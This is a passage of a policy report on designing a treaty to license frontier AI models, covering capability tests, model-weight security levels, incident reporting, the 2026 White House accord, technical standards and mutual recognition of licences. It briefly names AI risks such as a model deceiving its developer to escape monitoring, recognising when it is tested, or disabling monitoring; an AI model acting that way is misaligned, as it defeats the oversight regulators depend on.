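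Pass marks are the criteria least ready to be fixed internationally. Apart from the problem of elicitation, a set of 100 tasks is only a sample of what a hacker might try. A model that would complete 20% of all such tasks could easily score anywhere from 12 to 28 on a particular set, so a sharp limit at 20 would be falsely precise. This strengthens the case, familiar from banking, for comparing evaluators' results on the same models before setting a pass mark.

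The procedure is much easier to fix internationally, but its force depends on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines an American proposal for mandatory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute concludes that the rule would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A treaty should reverse the default, so that a developer has no licence until the regulator has decided. Developers could then fairly complain about delays, and the remedy is to fund the regulator properly.

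The procedure must also say when testing takes place. Evaluators cannot test a model before it is trained, so a regulator would have to decide whether to license a training run using evidence from the developer's previous models. It could then require tests at set stages and stop the run if results were worse than expected.

Access is easier to settle than it looks because some developers already grant it. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let CAISI test their models before release. They may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testing those versions matters because safeguards can hide abilities that someone who stole the model would soon uncover. A separate voluntary scheme for cyber tests could give US agencies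 access for up to 30 days, but its metrics and reporting requirements were still undisclosed in August, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). Without those details, foreign regulators could not rely on the results.

### Security levels for model weights

For security there is already a scale that a treaty could use. Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND set out five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each one is defined by the attack that a developer's security should usually be able to stop:

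| Level | Attackers | Approximate resources for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on ordinary operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

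The measures get much more demanding at the higher levels. Level 3 involves keeping weights on a few tightly controlled systems and limiting what any one employee can do. Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years and help from national security agencies.

Developers' own commitments are lower and hard to compare. Anthropic introduced a stricter standard in May 2025 that aimed to stop criminal gangs and most other attackers without state backing. It did not cover sophisticated insiders, so it does not quite match RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended levels 2 to 4 as targets, depending on what a model could do. The EU had a similar difficulty with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. It named RAND's level 3 in a draft, but in the final text it instead asks developers to state which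 attackers they defend against, including insiders and outsiders without state backing.

The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material shows how a treaty can grade security. One annex sorts nuclear material into three categories, mainly by type and amount, and another sets the protection each category needs during international transport. These are the rules for storing fresh plutonium on the way:

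| Category | Amount of plutonium | Protection in storage |
|---|---|---|
| III | More than 15 grams, up to 500 grams | An area with controlled access |
| II | More than 500 grams, less than 2 kilograms | Constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances |
| I | 2 kilograms or more | The same, plus background checks and guards in close contact with armed or other response forces |

An AI treaty could also have separate tables for how dangerous a model is and how much protection it needs. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and its properties haven't changed since 1980, but a model's category would depend on the capability tests, which are uncertain. Drafters could deal with this by putting every new frontier model in the highest category until its developer showed that a lower one was enough. Stealing plutonium also reduces the original stock, whereas a thief can copy model weights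 and leave the original untouched.

Levels 4 and 5 are politically awkward because the attackers are states, some of which would be parties to the treaty. The United States and China would each have to give the other a say in how well its own developers must keep out foreign spies. They might still agree on the level to reach, since each wants to protect its models from third countries and criminals. They are unlikely to agree on detailed measures, because every party's hackers would then know what to expect. This favours the goal-based approach used for ships' hulls. The treaty would specify which attackers developers must keep out, and each state would choose the methods.

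A sensible starting minimum would be level 3 for every frontier model, with a date for moving the most dangerous ones to level 4. Like the leverage ratio in banking, this minimum would apply regardless of how well a model did in its tests. However, even level 3 might delay some developers.

### When an incident report is due

Several governments already require developers to report serious incidents, so drafters can compare their rules. These differ mainly in whether someone must be hurt before a developer has to report.

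The EU's code of practice, which applies to developers that sign it, sets four deadlines for the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

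California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's law, which takes effect in January, largely follows California's definition but sets a 72-hour deadline.

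The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents (2025) has 29 items of information, seven of them compulsory. It covers what happened, who was harmed and which system was involved. It is not binding and sets no reporting deadline, but it would give regulators reports they could compare.

Suppose a developer covered by all these rules discovers on 1 March 2027 that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. Nobody has been hurt. On 10 March it learns that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient died. The hospital restores its systems the same day. The last row applies the 72-hour rule in the specimen annex:

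| Rules | Report on the theft | Report after the death |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 6 March | 20 March |
| California | None required | 25 March |
| New York | None required | 13 March |
| OECD framework | No deadline | No deadline |
| Specimen annex | 4 March, if theft counts as serious | 13 March |

The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The two American dates assume that the theft "resulted in" the death, which the developer's lawyers could dispute by blaming the criminals.

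A warning would be most useful at the time of the theft, when hospitals could still prepare, but the two American laws would allow the developer to tell nobody. The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters more than the reporting deadline. A treaty should cover stolen weights, escapes from a developer's control and attempts to disable monitoring, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This would produce more reports, some about trivial events, and regulators would need staff to sort them.

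Agreement on a definition may still take time. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, it had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Drafters could avoid some of this delay by listing types of event instead of using general words such as "critical".

Also, reports under national laws go to national authorities, so a treaty would have to add a duty to warn other states. Governments agreed to such a duty quickly for nuclear accidents. They adopted a convention on early notification in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force the next month. The analogy is limited, since other countries can detect a radioactive cloud for themselves but may have no sign of a stolen model.

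### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most prominent American agreement on frontier AI fixes very little of this. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page voluntary accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and it is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

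*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that developers agree to. They monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole system.

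The accord specifies who should check whom inside a company, but hardly anything about what the checks should involve. None of its four layers contains a standard test, a pass mark, a security level for model weights or a deadline for reporting incidents to a government. No public authority can refuse a release, and the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the companies had already adopted several of the practices.

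Even the requirement for an outside assessor is loose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or leave the main risks out of the assessment. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do them. Even so, two companies could clearly meet this commitment in very different ways.

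The accord could still help treaty drafters. Six large American companies have accepted the principle of outside assessment, which makes it harder for them to argue later that such assessment is unworkable. The accord's signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, and they said it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Whether to set standards now or wait

The case for waiting is that a treaty could make weak tests official. Once regulators had trained staff in a method and developers had built their procedures around it, both would have reasons to keep it. A model that passed an outdated test would get a licence, which the public might take as proof that it was safe. Testing methods are also changing quickly, and some current methods may already give false reassurance if models can recognise when they are being tested.

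But waiting has drawbacks too. National rules have already diverged on deadlines and on what counts as an incident, as the example of the stolen weights shows. As more countries pass laws, more regulators and companies will have committed to their own versions. New York could still rewrite its law to match California's before the New York law took effect, but differences between countries would be harder to remove after years of use. Developers will also keep training more dangerous models while governments look for a better test.

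These arguments apply to different criteria. Fixing tests and pass marks carries a real risk of locking in a bad method. The risk is small for a duty to report stolen weights, which will be useful whatever evaluators discover next year. The parties could therefore fix reporting and basic security at the start, and have every test in the annex expire after perhaps a year. If they failed to renew a test, the general duty to use an independent evaluator would remain, so models would still be tested.

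The table below therefore puts lasting duties in the treaty text and details that will age in a technical annex:

| Criterion | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test for named dangers during training and before release | Treaty text | States need it whichever tests turn out to be best. |
| Evaluator's independence and access to the model | Treaty text | Without them, no test result is reliable. |
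| Standard tests and method of elicitation | Amendable annex, with expiry dates | Models outgrow tests, and testers find better methods. |
| Rules for containing dangerous tests | Amendable annex | An accident can harm people abroad, and the precautions will change. |
| Pass marks | National choice at first, then the annex | Evaluators don't yet agree closely enough on how to measure. |
| Duty to protect weights, and the attackers to keep out | Treaty text | The kinds of attacker will change more slowly than their methods. |
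| Which models need which security level | Amendable annex | Models' abilities and attackers' methods both change. |
| Detailed security measures | National choice | States have good reason to keep them secret. |
| Types of incident to report, and the duty to warn other states | Treaty text | A narrow national definition can make any deadline useless. |
| Deadlines and reporting form | Amendable annex | Regulators will learn from experience what they need. |

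Letting each state set its own pass marks is the riskiest choice, because a government could test its own developer's model properly, get an alarming result and license it anyway. Until there is a common pass mark, the treaty should at least require regulators to send the other parties the test results and their reasons for granting the licence. Other governments could then object, or restrict the model in their own markets, before it was widely used.

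## Referring to technical standards written outside the treaty

Drafters can keep a treaty short by naming a standard written by someone else. A clause might require developers to follow a particular document on protecting model weights without repeating its contents. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. ISO and IEC, two international organisations that publish voluntary technical standards, describe it as replacing detailed requirements in a law with a reference to one or more standards. The standard then has legal force, even though private engineers with no power to make law may have written it.

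### Static and dynamic references

A static reference names one edition of a standard. Later revisions do not become part of the law, as the Standards Council of Canada (2018) explains in its guidelines for regulators. A dynamic reference points to whichever edition is in force at the time. The specimen clauses below refer to an invented security standard, FS-1:

| Static reference | Dynamic reference |
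|---|---|
| "Licence-holders shall protect model weights in accordance with Standard FS-1, 2027 edition." | "Licence-holders shall protect model weights in accordance with Standard FS-1, in the edition in force at the time." |

Suppose the standards body publishes a new edition in June 2029. It adds a limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, which would slow a thief. It also drops the rule that two employees must approve any copying of the weights, because companies found it inconvenient.

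| After June 2029 | Static reference | Dynamic reference |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers limit outgoing data? | Only once the parties update the clause | Yes, as soon as the new edition takes effect |
| Must two employees still approve copying? | Yes | No |
| Who decides whether the law changes? | The parties | The standards body |

The static clause leaves developers free to ignore a useful new protection, perhaps for years. Mahmuti (2017), in *Standards as Elements of the Regulatory Regime*, warns that static references quickly go out of date in sectors where technology changes fast. The dynamic clause avoids this, but it also lets a revision of the standard remove a safeguard without any government's agreement. Tacit acceptance lets governments vote on an amendment and object to it, whereas a dynamic reference to a private standard may let them do neither.

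A compromise is to put a dated reference to the standard in a technical annex and let a treaty body change the date after a short period for objections. The parties would know exactly which text applied, and an update could take months instead of years.

### The law of the sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a very broad dynamic reference. Each party must adopt laws on pollution from its ships that have at least the same effect as "generally accepted international rules and standards". The convention does not list these rules. In practice they come mostly from the IMO, which keeps revising them.

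The reference can extend the rules to states that never adopted them. Annex V of MARPOL, which covers rubbish from ships, is optional, but the US National Academies suggest that a party to the law of the sea convention may have to comply with it anyway because it is so widely recognised. The reference also gives port and coastal states "significant clout" over ships from countries that have not adopted the rules, according to *The "Other" Law of the Sea*.

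How far the convention binds its parties to IMO rules is disputed. IMLI (2020), a publication of the International Maritime Law Institute, accepts that the convention obliges its parties to apply these rules, but also notes the view that such precise technical provisions cannot bind a state that has not joined the treaty containing them. The convention doesn't define how many states must accept a rule before it counts as generally accepted.

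The vagueness of "generally accepted" matters less in shipping, where almost every maritime country has joined the main treaties. For AI, a hundred governments might endorse a test that neither the United States nor China used, and lawyers could dispute whether it was generally accepted. An AI treaty should therefore name each standard it refers to.

### The WTO and the sardines dispute

Two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements also rely on outside standards. The agreement on food safety and animal and plant health names three organisations, including the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that writes food standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade is not limited to standards from named organisations. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for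 achieving a legitimate aim.

A dispute over tinned fish showed how much force a treaty reference can give a voluntary standard. In 1989 the European Community reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru sold a related Pacific species. A 1978 Codex standard let sellers call such fish "X sardines" if the qualifying word X followed local law and custom and did not mislead consumers, as 松下 (2003) explains in *ＥＣの鰯の表示*. Peru began WTO proceedings in 2001.

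The Europeans objected that only a few countries had approved the Codex standard, according to Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names*. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in September 2002 that a standard could count under Article 2.4 even if the issuing body had not adopted it by consensus, as InforMEA, a UN-backed information service on environmental treaties, records. Peru won the case even though the European rule was older than the WTO.

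The ruling gives governments a reason to examine voluntary AI standards carefully before a treaty refers to them. A delegate may let a weak standard through a committee because it is voluntary, and it may become compulsory years later. Unlike minimum licensing criteria, the WTO rule is meant to discourage national rules that obstruct trade, so a country with a stricter rule may have to justify it. An AI treaty that names a standard should state that the standard is only a minimum, or developers could argue that regulators have no right to ask for more.

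### Whether later decisions become law in the United States

Changing a standard under a treaty does not necessarily change national law. The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, dealt with this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned rich countries from producing or using it after 2004, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on at their meetings.

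In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also agreed on conditions, including that governments should take available stocks into account. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the EPA should have subtracted the whole national stockpile, which appeared to be at least as large as the total allowance.

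The court ruled that the parties' decisions were "not 'law'" under the American statute, so the EPA could not have broken the law by departing from them. If the decisions were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body or let other countries amend a treaty without the Senate's consent. Judge Randolph compared the situation to a fuel-saving treaty whose members later agreed on a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit, which nobody would think had changed American traffic law.

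The ruling is narrower than it may sound. The court avoided deciding whether Congress could make such decisions binding if it clearly tried to. It also did not rule on a dynamic reference in the statute, which defined the Montreal Protocol to include later "adjustments adopted by the Parties". Both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments. Elsewhere the statute uses a static reference, to the protocol "as in effect on October 21, 1998".

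This is a serious problem for an AI treaty because the United States hosts most of the leading developers. If the treaty body adopted a new edition of a security standard, an American developer might have no duty to follow it, even if other parties thought the United States had agreed. The law also prohibits American agencies from using dynamic references in their own rules, a restriction that Bremer (2013) examines in *Incorporation by Reference*.

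The safest solution is for Congress to direct the licensing authority to adopt each new edition as a federal rule, after public comment. Courts could then enforce it like any other rule. The process would add months to every update, and an administration that disliked a new edition could refuse to adopt it. The treaty should therefore set a deadline for national adoption, so that other parties could at least treat a refusal as a breach.

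### Whether people can read the rules

Standards organisations often sell their documents, so people may have to pay to read rules that have legal effects. In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four European standards, on subjects including toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld its decision (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

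The EU Court of Justice overturned the refusal to disclose the standards on 5 March 2024. They were harmonised standards, which the Commission requests to support EU legislation, and the court considered them part of EU law because of their legal effects. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, according to IPPT's *Toy safety standards part of EU law* (2024). The court did not abolish copyright in the standards, a point the European standards bodies stressed in CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024).

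The judgment applies only in the EU, so an AI treaty would need its own rule on access. The parties could pay the standards body for the right to publish the text free of charge. This would probably cost much less than running a licensing authority, and it would let outside researchers look for weaknesses in the standard. Each state could keep the more sensitive security measures in its own confidential rules.

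### Who writes the standards

Companies have a strong interest in the wording of standards they will have to follow. The standards for the EU's AI Act come from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations.

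In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process closely. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and it requires a report every six months on matters including whether small companies and civil society can take part. It can refuse to give a finished standard legal effect. But it had told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and it considers the standards bodies responsible for the technical content.

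The complaint does not prove that companies weakened a standard. Consumer representatives also took part, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits the consumer group ANEC with contributing to the first standard from the beginning. Still, outsiders cannot easily judge a committee's balance if even the Commission has no list of the members' employers.

Industry capture of standards bodies could be worse for frontier AI, because a few companies employ many of the people who understand the newest models. Excluding those people would produce poor standards. A better rule would let them give evidence and draft text, but reserve most of the votes for government institutes and independent experts and require all members to disclose their employers and funding publicly.

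### The late European standards

The EU's experience also shows how a late standard can delay a law. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025.

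Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies could have complied without the standards, but they would have had to work out what the law's general requirements meant in practice. The Commission first proposed tying the starting dates to the readiness of supporting measures such as standards. Legislators chose fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

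The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amended the AI Act, postpones the duties for uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It gives the delayed standards as one reason. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time, although Raposo's main complaint is that the original rules demanded too much.

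The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Parliament's briefing describes the rest as still under development. They may be ready before December 2027, but a third missed deadline would pressure legislators to postpone the rules again.

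Fixed dates are still the better choice for an AI treaty. If licensing could not start until a standard was ready, companies that wanted to avoid licensing could delay it by working slowly on the committee writing the standard. But a fixed date is only credible if there are rules to apply when it arrives. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, but the Digital Omnibus lists these as delayed too. A treaty should therefore contain its fallback rules from the start.

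### Which documents a treaty could name today

None of the existing AI documents could supply all the conditions of a frontier licence. The main candidates have different gaps:

| Document | What it offers | What it lacks for frontier licensing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for how an organisation manages AI, which auditors can check | Limits on dangerous capabilities |
| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | Widely used requirements for managing information security | A list of attackers that every developer must keep out |
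| EN 18286 (2026) | A quality management system designed for the AI Act | Tests for frontier models; its main users are providers of high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Commitments on severe risks, security and incident reports | Common pass marks, and a say for countries outside the EU |
| RAND's security levels (2024) | Five levels defined by the attackers to keep out | An official body to revise them |
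| Guidance from the international network of government AI institutes (2026) | Methods for running automated tests | Pass marks and rules for interpreting results; China is not a member |
| OECD incident reporting framework (2025) | A common list of information to report | A deadline and a duty to report |

The two ISO/IEC standards and EN 18286 are management standards. They can help a regulator check whether a company has assigned responsibilities, kept records and followed its own procedures. A developer could do all of this well and still train a model too dangerous to license.

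The EU code is closest to what a frontier licence would need, but its legal status is weak. Regulators presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Following the code does not give a company this presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. The code also lets developers set many of their own risk limits, so two companies could follow it and accept different levels of danger.

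The government institutes have the most relevant expertise, but they do not present their tests as proof of safety. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK institute has said evaluations cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. A treaty could require regulators to use the institutes' methods, but a good result should not be enough for a licence. The standards that the UK institute is due to publish before the G20 summit in December 2026 might fill some of the gaps.

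The OECD framework is probably the easiest document for the treaty to refer to now, because a reporting form mainly has to be consistent, and the treaty itself can set the duty to report and the deadline. For security, drafters could copy RAND's descriptions of attackers into the treaty and refer to ISO/IEC 27001 only for basic security management. They should wait to refer to tests until a public body is responsible for keeping the tests up to date.

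### A checklist for a reference clause

A sound clause needs five elements. The wordings below continue the example of Standard FS-1:

| Element | Specimen wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Named body | "Annex I may list only standards from a body that lets the public read them free of charge and discloses its committee members' employers." | Hidden rules and hidden interests |
| Edition | "The 2027 edition of FS-1 applies until the technical body enters a later edition in Annex I." | Changes that no government has approved |
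| Review date | "Each entry expires after two years unless the technical body renews it." | Outdated rules |
| Objection right | "Any Party may object to a new edition within 60 days, giving technical reasons. The Parties shall vote on the objection within a further 30 days." | A weak or captured standard |
| Fallback | "If no edition is in force, the security rules in Annex II apply." | Late standards |

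The objection right resembles an EU procedure for harmonised standards. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission can keep it, restrict its use or withdraw its legal effect. In an AI treaty, the old edition should stay in force until the parties have voted, even if its review date passes first, so that a state can't create a gap in the rules just by objecting. If the new edition fixed an urgent weakness, national regulators could require it immediately, because the treaty would set only a minimum.

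The fallback rules should be at least as strict as the expected standard. If they were looser, developers would benefit from delays to the standard and might try to prolong them. Strict but clumsy rules, such as a ban on keeping model weights on any computer connected to the internet, would give developers a reason to help finish the standard on time.

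## Accepting licences issued by other states

Even if one state takes the lead in licensing each training run, every other country where the developer sells access to the model has to decide how far to rely on that state's judgement. Repeating all the tests would be slow, and few governments have the experts to do it. If they all accepted the foreign licence without checking anything, one regulator's mistake could reach every market.

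### Four arrangements

Under automatic recognition, a treaty obliges each party to accept the others' licences as long as they meet the common minimum. Under negotiated mutual recognition, particular governments agree to accept each other's licences or test results. An equivalence determination is one state's own decision, usually revocable, that another state's regime achieves comparable results. A state can also accept only foreign test results and make the licensing decision itself.

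| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recognition | All the parties, when they adopt the treaty | Proof that the issuing state's requirements meet the minimum | A state refuses licences issued below the minimum, or leaves the treaty |
| Negotiated mutual recognition | The governments that sign the agreement | Each regulator's study of the other's rules and work | One side gives the notice the agreement requires |
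| Equivalence determination | The importing state alone | Its own comparison of the two regimes | The importing state revokes the decision or lets it expire |
| Acceptance of test results | The importing state, for each licence | The full test report and the tester's qualifications | The importing state stops accepting that tester's reports |

Since 1981 OECD members have had to accept one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. A similar arrangement would suit AI in one respect, because two governments may agree on what a test found and disagree about how much risk to accept. However, AI evaluators do not yet have test methods as settled as those for chemicals.

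### Article 33 of the Chicago Convention

Civil aviation uses automatic recognition. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires states to accept one another's pilot licences and certificates of airworthiness if the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards" set under the convention. South Africa quotes this rule in *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*, a paper for ICAO's 2022 Assembly.

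When a Kenyan airline flies a Kenyan-registered aircraft to Singapore, Singapore must accept the aircraft's certificate and the captain's licence if Kenya's requirements meet those in ICAO's annexes. If a requirement falls short, Singapore can refuse the certificate or licence issued under it. A New Zealand captain over the international age limit therefore needs permission from each country on the route.

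Without the annexes, Singapore would have to assess Kenyan law for itself or accept anything that Kenya called a licence. Drafters who choose specimen clause A, the bare licensing duty, therefore cannot sensibly add automatic recognition.

Article 33 has two gaps that matter for AI. It refers to a state's requirements but not to how well the regulator applies them, so a country with good laws and poor inspectors can qualify. Audits can partly close this gap. It also covers only certificates from the state where the aircraft is registered. If a French airline buys an American jet and registers it in France, European regulators must decide for themselves how much of the American design approval to accept.

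The rule can also stop a state from acting on a suspicion. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, the US regulator kept foreign-registered DC-10s out of American airspace even after European governments had inspected theirs and cleared them to fly. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 1981 that the ban broke Article 33, because the regulator had not found those governments' requirements to be below ICAO's minimum. An AI treaty should let a state suspend a foreign-licensed model immediately, but require the state to justify or lift the suspension within a few weeks.

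### The Boeing 737 MAX

New software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's staff. Other regulators largely relied on the FAA's work. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional committee later found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*.

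Under an agreement between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA, the regulator in the manufacturer's country did most of the work and the other validated the result. According to an FAA account, a joint board asked in 2015 for a plan to reduce the second regulator's involvement to 20% by 2022, which would save time and money. The eventual aim, according to EASA slides, was to accept as many approvals as possible without any technical assessment. The third version of the plan dates from August 2018, about two months before the first MAX crash. It came too late to affect the MAX's approval, but it shows that both agencies intended to rely on each other even more.

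Other regulators' trust in the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX broke down within days of the second crash, on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, and EASA did so on 12 March. The FAA, which knew the design best, waited until 13 March.

EASA then carried out what it called its own "objective and independent assessment" of the modified aircraft. The FAA published its final approval on 20 November 2020 and EASA gave its approval in late January 2021, so the second assessment added about two months. That is a minor delay for an aircraft that may fly for 25 years, but it could be a large part of an AI model's time at the frontier.

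The change went beyond one aircraft. Bloomberg's *Europe Pledges Full Scrutiny of US Jets as Max Signoff Nears* (2021) reported that EASA had been getting less involved in projects the FAA had approved, according to Patrick Ky, then its director. "We have stopped this trend", he said. EASA would also look more closely at aircraft from Canada and Brazil. Two members of the US Congress objected that EASA was abandoning an established practice, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021). Relations later recovered, and Ky's successor, Florian Guillermet, told the Reuters reporters Hepher and Plucinska that EASA and the FAA were working as "trustful partners".

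Foreign regulators who accepted the FAA's approval were also relying on Boeing employees, perhaps without knowing how much. The same could happen with AI if state A licensed a model based on the developer's own tests and state B accepted the licence. B should ask who ran each test, and give less weight to a licence based mainly on the developer's work.

### Equivalence in financial regulation

The EU often lets foreign financial firms or exchanges serve its market if the European Commission finds their home rules equivalent to its own. Each decision covers one area of business, such as share trading, so a country's rules can be equivalent in one area and not in another. The two main US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, use a similar method called substituted compliance. A foreign firm may follow certain home-country rules in place of the American ones, usually subject to conditions.

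Both sides compare outcomes, so the foreign rules can be worded differently. The regulator identifies the purpose of its own rule, finds the foreign rules with the same purpose, and checks whether the foreign authority enforces them. It then decides whether any remaining difference matters.

In 2016 the European Commission accepted American regulation of clearing houses, the firms that guarantee trades if one side cannot pay. EU rules required enough collateral to cover two days of price changes, but a clearing house could first offset its clients' opposing positions. American rules required enough for only one day, but calculated separately for each client. The Commission accepted the American approach for clients' positions in exchange-traded derivatives. For clearing members' own positions, it accepted American regulation only on condition that the collateral covered two days.

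Comparing outcomes would be harder for AI than for finance, where a regulator can at least express both rules in money. States could compare two AI regulators by giving each a model secretly trained to have a dangerous ability and checking whether both find it. B would probably learn more about A's regulator from a few such trials than from a long study of A's statutes.

#### How Switzerland lost its equivalence

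Equivalence can also become a bargaining tool. Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* explains that, from January 2018, EU investment firms had to use EU exchanges or equivalent foreign ones to trade shares that were traded in the EU. The Commission recognised the Swiss exchanges for only one year, and made an extension depend on progress towards a framework agreement that would govern much of Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU.

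In December 2018 the Commission extended equivalence for the Swiss stock exchange by six months, with the support of all member states, according to Agence Europe's *Member States validate Commission's decision to extend equivalence for Swiss stock exchange* (2018). It wanted a "full, final and clear endorsement" of the agreement before any further extension, as Mondaq's *The Future Of The EU Equivalence Assessment For Swiss Trading Venues* noted. The Swiss government asked for clarifications instead. Equivalence expired on 30 June 2019 because of the lack of progress, Agence Europe's *Equivalence for Swiss stock exchange expired on Sunday 30 June* (2019) reported.

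The dispute was not about the quality of Swiss regulation. The Swiss Bankers Association insisted in *Viability of Swiss stock exchange infrastructure protected* (2019) that Switzerland had long met all the requirements. The banks had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Commission had twice recognised the exchanges.

Switzerland's prepared response was to ban exchanges in the EU from trading certain Swiss companies' shares from 1 July (Swiss Federal Department of Finance, *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure*, 2019). The EU restriction applied only to shares traded in the EU, so it no longer covered these shares, and European firms could keep buying them in Switzerland (FOW, 2019). The EU also failed to get its agreement, because Switzerland abandoned the negotiations in 2021.

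A government could use AI licences in the same way, for example by threatening to stop recognising another country's models during a tariff dispute. Developers and their customers would have no similar way around it. A treaty could allow states to withdraw recognition only for safety or security reasons, and require them to give evidence. But governments can usually find a security reason when they want one, so an independent panel should be able to review the decision.

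### What AI law and diplomacy provide so far

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 39*), a body in another country may assess AI systems for the EU market if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the European requirements or an equivalent standard. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, links this to the EU's WTO commitments and favours mutual recognition of assessment results.

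Article 39 would still not make a foreign licence valid in the EU, because the foreign body would be checking the system against EU law. The article is also part of the rules on high-risk systems. The rules for frontier models do not use these assessment bodies, so an American evaluator could not rely on Article 39 to get its tests of a frontier model accepted.

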